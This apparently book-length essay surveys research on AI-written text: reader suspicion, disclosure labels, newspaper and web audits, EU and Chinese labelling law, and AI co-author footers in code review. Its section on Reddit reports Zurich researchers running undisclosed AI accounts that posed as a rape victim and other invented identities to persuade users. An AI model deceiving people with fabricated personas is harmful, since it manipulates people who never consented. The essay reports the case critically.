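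The more a participant suspected a partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative the partner seemed and the less warmth the participant felt. This held after the researchers accounted for how much the partner had actually used them, so partners who typed everything themselves were also judged less favorably when suspected.

Actual use of smart replies had the opposite effect, making partners seem more cooperative and likeable, probably because the suggestions were unusually cheerful. The software assigned smart replies at random, so the researchers could estimate this effect by comparing partners who had them with partners who didn't.

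Both results are possible because people were bad at telling who was using smart replies. The correlation between suspicion and actual use was only 0.22, so actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in suspicion. Suspicion may have led to dislike, but a curt or evasive partner may also have seemed more like a machine. In either case, people thought less of partners who wrote curtly by hand than of partners who sent smart replies like "Sounds great!"

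### Altered posts without labels

Zhu and Molnar kept the text the same and changed what readers knew. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) varied the text instead, comparing real posts from before 2020 with versions reworked by a model. Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, and was told nothing about AI until after rating them.

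The altered posts scored only 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a difference much larger than a tenth of a point in either direction. The researchers had expected the clearer writing to raise trust, but it didn't, and any suspicions participants had didn't lower it. Participants were later asked who had written the posts, and when unsure they seem to have assumed the author was human, as Zhu and Molnar's readers did.

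One of the prompts had the model add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy than posts the model had only refined, although the named author had never had the idea and no one had checked it. This is a more serious problem than crediting an author with the model's wording, because a reader who credits the author of a project update with an extra insight may later rely on her for it.

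Some participants said afterwards that they had judged posts partly by whether the text sounded like AI. They rated the altered posts slightly lower than the originals, while those who said they hadn't done this rated the altered posts slightly higher. The correlation is weak, and participants answered the question after a task about spotting AI. But the result fits the pattern in the other experiments, in which AI writing hurts the sender mainly when the reader is thinking about AI.

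### Accusations in book reviews

Experiments can't show how often people suspect AI use when no researcher has raised the subject, but book reviews offer some evidence. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and counted how many claimed the book was machine-written.

Only 38 did, or 4.4%. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, which ranged from gardening to computer security. These complaints come from unhappy readers, so the rate among all readers is presumably lower.

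Some accusers had good evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide complained that its author didn't exist, and reviewers of a colouring book pointed to strange details in the pictures. But of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify by evidence, seven included none, and many of the rest cited shallow content or a formulaic style.

At least two accusations were certainly false, because the books were published before ChatGPT was released. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book from 2018, and another wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean dull.

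The rate of AI accusations varies with a book's subject. Among reviews that strongly complained of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI writing, so the difference doesn't prove that the accusations are unfair. But all six accusations in computer security were about guides to certification exams, which follow a published syllabus and would sound formulaic whoever wrote them.

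The accusations had no visible effect on sales. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their categories, compared with 7 for the others. But Dibia sampled only bestsellers, so any book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller lists would be missing from the data.

### Who gets wrongly suspected

Among people who write their own messages, some attract more suspicion than others. Jakesch and colleagues found that different readers tended to pick out the same profiles as machine-written, and they were wrong every time. Readers mistook dry lists of information for AI writing, so someone who naturally writes that way will be suspected by one reader after another. In the illustrative table, if readers assumed a 20% chance of AI use for most people and 80% for her, she would get a 3.6 for work that would get her colleagues a 5.4.

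People who write in a second language are probably at particular risk, because they can attract suspicion both for making grammatical mistakes and for correcting them. Several of the Amazon reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, and one couldn't decide whether a book was "AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language." The skilled readers in the study by Russell and colleagues took flawless grammar as a sign of AI.

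Detection software may add to the problem for some groups. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites work by Chambers and Kelley in which a detector flagged posts more often in a collection of Reddit writing by people who were probably autistic. This is slightly stronger evidence than anecdote, but the detector was built for GPT-2, so little can be inferred about current ones.

*Unspectacular Feed* notes that people wrongly flagged for using AI may have to prove that they made their own work or hand over records of how they made it. Universities have seen the most serious disputes. Molnar told Dolan that vigilance among instructors can turn into "full-on paranoia", and pointed to a growing number of lawsuits by students whom colleges had failed or expelled over suspected AI use. He and Zhu began their research partly because he wondered whether academics were living in a bubble, and their evidence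 suggests that academics were.

Nobody yet knows what makes people outside universities start to suspect that a text was written by AI. Having used AI doesn't seem to be enough. Zhu and Molnar are now testing whether people become suspicious when the stakes are high or after a bad experience, such as finding out that a touching message came from a chatbot. If bad experiences are the cause, some people could end up trusting everything they read while others trust very little.

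In *Most people do not realize when a personal message…*, an article for The Conversation, Molnar advises people who want a message to sound heartfelt to phone, leave a voicemail or say it in person. This is good advice for people who are comfortable talking, but it is less helpful to someone who writes because she finds it hard to speak in her second language, and who may already be among the people most likely to be suspected of using AI.

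## Public communication: audits of AI text, label experiments and labelling law

An institution that has to write to thousands of people can't phone each of them, as Molnar advises. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, the diversity office of Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college's students about looking after one another. The office credited ChatGPT in brackets at the end and described the text as a paraphrase. Students were angry that administrators had used a machine to write a message about community. An associate dean apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT poor judgement. Two of the office's leaders stepped back from their roles while the college reviewed the incident.

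The email referred to "shootings" in Michigan although there had been only one, an error that careful proofreading would have caught. But the students complained mainly about sincerity, as one would expect from the experiments on apologies. They knew about ChatGPT only because the office had disclosed its use in the email. Without that disclosure, the email would probably have passed for an ordinary official message, and administrators elsewhere may have concluded that it is safer not to disclose.

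### How much published text comes from a model

Most newspapers that publish AI-written text do not disclose it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers, some of whom work for Pangram's maker, then searched 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven of them (3.5%) contained one. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two of the other 14 banned AI-generated content altogether.

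False positives probably account for little of the total. Pangram flagged only five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be entirely human work. In a test of 1,000 articles, labels from a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. The researchers attribute the disagreement to how the two programs treat mixed text. The 9% figure is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of the share of articles that a model had some part in, but much less reliable for the share that a model wrote.

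The share of articles flagged also varied widely with a newspaper's circulation and an article's language. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 but only 1.7% in larger ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation seems unlikely to explain the language gap, because Pangram's AI scores usually fell when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages.

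The AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, including politicians and chief executives, and it hardly ever flagged regular columnists. Politicians' staff drafted their op-eds long before ChatGPT, so readers may have lost less than the 4.6% figure suggests. Advice columns are different, because someone who writes in presumably wants a person to think about the letter. Pangram flagged part of a Washington Post columnist's reply to a reader who had written about feeling lonely.

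Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. The AI-labelled articles may have come from newspapers that check less anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI alone on accuracy. But the errors show that newspapers published many of these articles without checking them properly.

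Reporters who write their own articles can still publish AI text unknowingly when they quote a source. Pangram classified one article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it about trees on school campuses, which the source had probably supplied already written.

Press offices were early users of AI writing tools. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 537,413 corporate press releases, 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 15,919 United Nations press releases and 304 million job advertisements. Its method estimates the AI share of a whole collection, not of each document, by finding the mixture of known human and known AI writing that best matches the collection's words. By late 2024, the estimated share was about 24% for corporate releases on one distribution service, Newswire,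 18% for the complaints and 14% for the UN releases. For job advertisements, which the researchers could follow only to October 2023, it was 3% to 4% overall but 14% among small firms founded after 2015.

To test the method, the researchers mixed human and AI text in known proportions. Every estimate for complaints was between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points too high. A collection that was 15% AI produced an estimate of 17.1%, so the true figure behind the 18% estimate is probably nearer 16%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call their results a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited or that reads convincingly like human writing. They could still be right, since nobody has measured how much this missed text lowers the estimates.

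Complaints were slightly more likely to contain AI text in areas with fewer graduates (19.9% against 17.4%). This fits the more hopeful argument about job applications, that a model can help people who have a good case but write badly. A regulator reading a complaint about a bank charge has little need to know who phrased it.

Scientific journals usually require authors to disclose AI use, but few authors do. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that by March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of publications in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal with such a policy, and that only a small number acknowledged using AI. The detector flagged 40% of the papers that did acknowledge it. Some of the others may have used AI too lightly for the detector to find. Both the flags and the acknowledgements fall far short of a full count of papers that used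 AI.

Estimates for the web as a whole are further apart. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% a month later, across all languages. Unlike the Pew study, it corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Pew's detector would have to miss about six in ten AI pages for that alone to explain the gap, so the studies probably also differ in the pages they sampled and in how much AI editing they counted as AI writing.

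| Study | Texts | Share judged AI-written | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9.1% of articles | 0.1% of older opinion pieces flagged |
| Liang and colleagues | Newswire press releases, September 2024 | 23.8% of text | 2.3 to 3.0 points too high in tests |
| Same study | Consumer complaints, August 2024 | 17.7% of text | 1.5 to 2.3 points too high |
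| Same study | UN press releases, third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% of text | 2.5 to 3.2 points too high |
| *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* | Medical journal articles, March 2025 | 11.2% of articles | Up to 2.2% flagged per month before chatbots were popular |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English webpages, July 2026 | 10% of pages | About 1% of .com pages flagged in 2021 |
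| Visokay and colleagues | Webpages in all languages, August 2026 | About 24% of pages | 22.9% to 24.4% after correction |

Growth figures also differ depending on whether they cover all pages online or only new articles. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all webpages still online has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that about half of new English articles are mainly AI-generated, and that this share has barely moved since early 2025. Both estimates can be right, because if half of each year's new pages are AI-generated, the AI share of all pages keeps rising for years as they are added to older pages that people wrote.

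Much of this text is on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found AI writing on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which includes the sites of hair salons and roofing firms, and on 11.6% in the most connected part. A roofing firm that uses AI to write its homepage is hardly deceiving customers about anything they care about.

### Trust in the source, belief in the claim, and sharing

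If publishers did label their AI text, readers might trust the source less, believe the claim less or stop sharing it. Readers can apparently think less of an outlet for using AI and still believe what it reports. In an experiment by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, American readers found news less trustworthy when a label attributed it to AI, but did not judge the articles less accurate.

The best evidence on how AI labels affect belief comes from Britain. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. Most label experiments rely on people who sign up for online surveys, but this sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it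 represents the public much better.

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for basic income or on general worry about misinformation.

Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage. The fall in perceived accuracy works out at roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. They suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, the label's effect on belief may already be smaller than it was in 2024, when about half the sample had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

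In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans how far they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They then showed them a message in favour of the policy and asked again to see whether they had changed their minds. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written theirs, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

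Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so people hadn't overlooked it.

A fall in perceived accuracy as large as the British one would be about 4 points on this scale, and the American study was probably large enough to detect it. The wording of the labels may explain the difference. "An expert AI model" is flattering and may have offset any doubts raised by the word "AI". Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm views and had the model argue from evidence. Readers may judge such arguments by their content, whoever wrote them. The result doesn't extend to messages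 that depend on personal experience.

Labels seem to matter more on headlines than on reasoned arguments. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Readers took the AI label to mean that AI had done everything without supervision. The label may matter more on headlines because they give readers little to judge except the source.

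Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* recounts that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentioned AI did little to change whether people intended to engage with those posts. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a false claim therefore does better to warn people that it may be misleading than to say how it was made.

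### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels can also affect the items that don't carry them. Suppose 40 out of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers have time to put warnings on 20 of the false ones. A reader who sees no warning may assume that the headline passed a check, although a quarter of the 80 unmarked headlines are false. This is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which unlabelled items gained credibility when only some items carried warnings.

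Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that when AI-generated images carried labels, participants more often believed false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants also became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. People seem to treat image labels as evidence of whether a claim is true, even though the labels only concern who made the image, and a human-made image can also accompany a false claim.

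No study has clearly shown the effect for text. Altay and Gilardi tested for it with headlines and didn't find it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that false claims may affect people differently in text and in images. In the American persuasion experiment, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. So readers don't automatically take a missing label as proof of a human author, at least when a researcher asks them.

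The newspaper figures show that readers could infer little about an article's accuracy from a missing label. If the error rates in the two samples held for all flagged and unflagged articles, about 8.3% of articles would contain a false claim. Among unlabelled articles, the rate would be 5% if every AI article were labelled, but 8.2% at the disclosure rate Russell and colleagues found.

Platforms don't label AI content reliably either. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI markers received a label. Those markers exist mainly for images, audio and video, so automatic labelling of text-only posts is likely to be even less reliable.

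### Undisclosed arguments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some of the comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, sex, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and none of its members had agreed to take part.

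The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. In a draft of their results, the researchers had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The human comments were whatever users happened to post, and many were presumably casual, so the ratio probably exaggerates the gap between a model and a person trying to persuade. The researchers also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments, which is consistent with Zhu and Molnar's experiments on unprompted readers.

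Judging by the work of Gallegos and colleagues, a label might not have weakened the arguments much, but it would have discredited the life stories. "I was raped, and this is what I think" has no force once readers know that a model wrote it, while the quality of an argument about immigration doesn't depend on who makes it. Hiding the author makes the most difference for this kind of personal testimony, which experiments on policy messages leave out.

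### Article 50(4) and its exception

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required some public text to carry a label. The duty falls on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use AI in their work, whereas the marking duty in Article 50(2) falls on AI providers. Deployers must clearly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

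The duty to label AI-written text has a large exception. Publishers don't need to label text that a person has reviewed or an editor has had control over, as long as a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Code of Practice that the European Commission announced in June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) also has a section for deployers. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that those who sign it agree to use labels or icons that people will notice under normal conditions, keep policies for human review before publication, and make sure that someone holds editorial responsibility. Newspapers, broadcasters and other media services may rely on their existing procedures and professional standards.

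The exception is reasonable because, in public information, who is responsible for the words usually matters more than who wrote them. Someone reading a council's flood warning needs it to be right and needs to know whom to blame if it isn't. The British experiment suggests that a label would make people trust a correct warning slightly less, for no benefit. Altay and Gilardi's readers would also take the label to mean that nobody had supervised the AI, which would be false of text covered by the exception. The exception gives publishers a reason to check their text, since they then don't have to label it.

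However, the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, and readers can't see whether it took place. An editor who only skimmed an article could still claim to have reviewed it. The American papers in the audit were outside this law, but most of them presumably had editors and publishers who were responsible for what they printed, and 41% of the AI-generated articles that the researchers checked still contained false claims. Established publishers already carry editorial responsibility, so they may be able to use the exception without doing anything new and leave nearly all their AI text unlabelled.

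No one reviews most of the text that still needs a label. A website that publishes hundreds of unreviewed articles a day has the least to lose from ignoring the rule, and a regulator would have trouble finding all such sites. The few scrupulous publishers that label their text would then bear most of the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann warn of this problem with unenforced disclosure rules in general.

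The argument for the exception is stronger where readers can hold the publisher to account, and it would be stronger still if publishers had to state publicly how they use AI and who checks the results. The Code already requires signatories to have review policies, so publishing them would take little extra work. Russell and colleagues similarly recommend that newspapers publish standards on which uses need disclosure and ask every outside contributor for a statement about AI. These statements would help with guest op-eds, where the editor may not know how much of the text a model wrote.

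Article 50(4) hardly applies to correspondence. The Vanderbilt email would almost certainly have needed no label even in Europe, because it went to the students of one college and administrators had signed it. The Reddit comments are harder to classify. The Zurich researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, which might count as human review, but nobody openly took responsibility for the comments.

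### China's rules

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, make no general exception for text that an editor has approved. AI services must add visible labels to certain kinds of output, including text from chatbots and writing tools, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for those hidden labels and tell readers when content is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. A user can ask a service for output without a visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

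As written, this rule covers far more text than the European one. Readers also learn less from its label about who is responsible for the text, because an article that an expert has checked line by line gets the same label as one that nobody has read. As elsewhere, enforcement is difficult because the metadata is lost when someone copies a chatbot's answer into a post.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which issued the measures with three other government bodies, seems to use AI for some of its own writing. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram. All ten sources scored close to zero in 2021, but by early 2026 four showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. Pangram flagged an average of 13% of each Cyberspace Administration document, one of the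 highest scores. Pangram helped fund the study, and its accuracy in Chinese has had little independent testing. *Military Review*, a US Army journal, averaged 10%, while the White House science office and the AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, showed no sign of AI.

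## Tool footers and how labelled work is reviewed

Labelling laws mostly don't cover correspondence, but some tools label their output anyway. A tool footer is a label that the software adds automatically, such as a "sent using" tag on a chat message or a line crediting an AI as co-author of some code. Readers can see it, unlike a watermark, and the sender may not have chosen to include it.

Programmers probably see more of these footers than anyone else. Code review also provides the best evidence of what readers do with labelled work, because colleagues review most important code before it is used and much of that review is public.

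### The footers in use

Programmers save their work in "commits", sets of changes that each carry a short message. By custom, a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the message credits a second person. Coding tools now add this line too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, names Claude as co-author in the commits it makes.

Other footers appear on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that someone else reviews before the project accepts them. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified the work of two other coding agents, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, by the product links that the agents leave in the text. Some tools add a "generated with" note instead.

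Chat services can do the same. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* describes how its author lets an agent post in Slack, a workplace chat service, through a connector that adds a visible "sent using" tag to each message. It comments that "some platforms tell on you", which suggests that the sender has little say in whether the tag appears.

| Footer | Who adds it | What a reader can infer | Can the user remove it? |
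|---|---|---|---|
| "Sent using" tag in Slack | The connector | An agent sent the message | Apparently not |
| Claude co-author line on a commit | Claude Code | Claude worked on the change | Yes, before sharing the commit |
| Copilot co-author line on a commit | Microsoft's editor, VS Code | Copilot contributed something | Yes, in the settings |
| Codex or Cursor link on a pull request | The coding agent | The agent worked on the change | Yes, by editing the description |

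None of these footers shows how much the tool wrote or whether a person checked the result. The "sent using" tag doesn't show who chose the words, since an agent can send a message its user dictated.

### Credit for work the AI didn't do

In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code could now credit Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as co-author of commits containing AI-generated code. Users could set this to "off" for no credit, "chatAndAgent" to credit Copilot for code from the chat feature, or "all" to credit it for any AI-generated code, including the suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

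The setting was off by default until April 16, when a change to the editor switched the default to "all". According to Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, VS Code then credited Copilot on commits it had not helped with, even for people who had disabled the AI features. The editor stopped doing this after users complained.

The fear in the headline is plausible. A programmer whose employer bans AI tools would have had a record under her name that she had used one, and would have had trouble proving she hadn't.

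The new default would have misled readers even without the error. Under "all", a programmer who accepted one suggestion for finishing a line would get the same footer as one who had Copilot write an entire feature. A reviewer who took the footer to mean "AI wrote this" would greatly overestimate how much of the first programmer's code came from AI.

### Missing credit

A missing footer also doesn't show that a person wrote everything. The developer of Lutris, a program for running games on Linux, removed Claude's credit from the project after people complained about the use of AI. The code itself stayed, so readers knew less about who wrote it than they had before the complaints.

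Missing footers are common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found no footer or AI-owned account to confirm AI involvement in 38% of the 4.6 million pull requests that an initial search had linked to AI agents. For nearly all of these, the only sign of AI was the name of the branch, a programmer's working copy of the code. Anyone can name a branch anything, so some were probably human work, but others must have been AI work with no footer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in a single project, which could not estimate its share of agent-written code beyond the commits that carried a footer.

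A footer that labels a whole pull request can be accurate and still hide who wrote each part. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a single request may contain an outline written by a person, code and tests written by a model, and later repairs by a person. The book advises deciding which reviewing decision the label should influence, then labelling the smallest piece of work whose record will survive as the code moves through the project. It also stresses that a label does not verify anything by itself.

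### Advertising or information

Programmers disagree about whether these lines belong in a project's history. In an online discussion, a developer posting as hughsie praised an AI code reviewer called CodeRabbit and asked how to credit it, giving Claude's co-author line as an example. Another developer, ebassi, asked hughsie not to, because such lines are "free advertising" in a place that nobody can change later. ebassi also argued that the lines don't help historians of the project, because nobody could reproduce the result even with access to the same model, and said that anyone who wanted to disclose AI help should do it in the pull request's description.

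The objection that these footers are advertising is fair. The vendor's software writes the footer, and the vendor benefits from having its product's name in thousands of projects whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

Hughsie thought it would be a bit disingenuous to leave out the AI after only asking an agent to write the patch, and wondered who the author was. Ebassi answered that it was whoever reviewed the patch, since an agent isn't a person and can't claim authorship. Hughsie was using "author" for whoever chose the words and ebassi for whoever was committed to them, which are separate roles in Goffman's scheme.

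Ebassi agreed that disclosure helps maintainers, the people who run a project, to review contributions from others, but objected to a permanent line in the history. Ebassi thought that line would help only someone who wanted to find and undo AI-assisted changes years later. That may be more useful than ebassi allowed, for example if a model turned out to have made the same security mistake in hundreds of places.

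A participant from Budgie, a Linux desktop environment, offered a compromise. Budgie reserves "Co-authored-by" for humans and uses "Assisted-by" for substantial help from AI tools. Ebassi asked whether a text editor's autocomplete would count and was told it probably would if it wrote more than half the code. "Assisted-by" avoids calling a program an author, but people still have to decide how much help to report.

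Another participant warned that employees who reveal AI use lower their value to the company and may eventually lose their jobs to the same AI. Experiments in many settings have found that senders are penalized for disclosing AI use, so a programmer who believes the warning has good reason to delete the footer.

### Labels that a sender writes

The signatures in *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* show whether the words are the author's or the agent's, which Slack's tag does not. The author expects correspondents to learn the difference after two or three messages.

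There is no label for messages that the author "mostly" wrote. The author tried to word one for messages nobody had read before sending, but every attempt contradicted itself. A person can't claim to have written words she has never seen, so those messages have to be sent as the agent's.

The labels also depend on checks. Before sending a message, the software requires a fresh record that someone or something has read the whole thread, reviewed the draft and rechecked the facts. The last check happens at the moment of sending because facts may have changed since the draft was approved. The author's own settings require that the author see the exact text of every message the agent sends.

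This is much more informative than a vendor's footer, but only for people who know and trust the author, because recipients can't see the checks. The author has published the system for others to use, and each user decides what the agent may send without approval, so the same label could mean that one sender read the text carefully and another didn't read it at all.

### What reviewers report

If labels are useful, people who see them should review the work differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered the same questions about pull requests by human developers and those generated mainly by AI.

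Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored work less, while 10.9% trusted it more. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving it.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
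| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve anyway and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

By their own answers, reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code (65.0% against 52.1%), but less likely to treat tests as sufficient grounds for approval. This makes sense if a model wrote both the code and the tests, because both can contain the same mistake about what the program should do, and the code will still pass.

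Reviewers reported using about three checking methods on average for both human-written and AI-written code, but they chose different ones. Just over half said they sometimes trusted a human author's reasoning when the logic was complicated, whereas only 15% said they would trust AI output because it passed its tests. For AI-written code, they also gave higher priority to running the code themselves and lower priority to writing feedback.

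A footer supplies little of what reviewers in the survey said they wanted. The AI tool's reputation influenced initial trust for 32.3% of respondents, while the expertise of the person who prompted it influenced initial trust for 57.5%. When Rahman and colleagues asked what would make reviewing more efficient, 35.6% chose a summary of which parts AI had generated and which parts people had edited, compared with only 11.7% for human-authored work.

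Reviewers also wanted someone to take responsibility. The share choosing a statement like "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-authored code to 33.9% for AI-authored code, while the share asking for a named maintenance owner hardly differed. Many reviewers evidently want more than a name; they want a person to say that she understands the change and will look after it. A co-author line doesn't give them this, because it names a program that can't understand the change or look after it.

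Respondents who found AI-authored code harder to approve most often said that the model lacked context about the project (64 of 158). Others mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, changes too large to follow, and the lack of an author who could answer questions. One wrote, "I have to figure it out myself," because there was no author's intent to appeal to.

Respondents were describing their own behaviour, and the survey's design may have exaggerated the differences. The question about human-authored code always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could easily see what the researchers were comparing. Even so, about half gave the same main reason for approving a change in both cases, and weak tests or unclear purpose stopped reviews about equally often for both kinds of code.

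### Experiments that changed only the label

An experiment with 385 participants found no such caution. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), participants reviewed code and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The revision was labelled as human or AI and was either correct or incorrect, and the code was either simple or complex.

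The AI label had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted good revisions or rejected bad ones. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was harder to understand, and there was no sign that the label made them more cautious with such code. These results give little reason to expect a label to protect a project from bad code.

An older experiment did find a small effect from labelling. In 2020, Huang and colleagues had 37 students review pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine, while recording their eye movements and brain activity. Rahman and colleagues report that participants accepted the machine-labelled requests slightly less often. But the machine was supposed to be an automated repair tool from before modern language models, so participants may have had good reason to distrust it.

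In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how people handled faulty code rather than whether they accepted it. They had Copilot write parts of three small Java programs, using prompts chosen to make it produce mistakes, such as giving lions feathers in a zoo management program. Twenty-eight participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes per program to find and fix the mistakes. Half knew that Copilot had written the code.

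Disclosure helped participants fix more bugs in this study. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs, about seven per person, and the other group fixed 44.6%, a little more than five. The informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more for help and reported a higher mental workload.

Eleven of the 14 participants said afterwards that, without the disclosure, they hadn't realised AI had written the code. Many participants thought Copilot's code was well formatted and easy to read, and in some respects better than human code. They also noticed mistakes they thought no person would make, such as hard-coding the expected answers to the sample problems. If people know what kinds of mistake a tool makes, a label can help them decide where to look. Several participants said they paid more attention to the logic of AI-written code and less to the syntax.

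The study is small, and the difference in bug fixing only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). All the code contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether the label would also have led people to waste time on good code. Copilot has also improved greatly since then, so someone who remembers its old mistakes could now look in the wrong places.

### Why caution in a survey may not appear in behaviour

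The survey and the experiment by Singh and colleagues asked about different things, which could explain why they seem to disagree. In the experiment, the code was the same under both labels. Survey respondents may have been comparing large AI-authored pull requests from strangers who couldn't explain them with the work of colleagues they had known for years. Those differences could fully justify their greater caution, even if the AI label itself had no effect.

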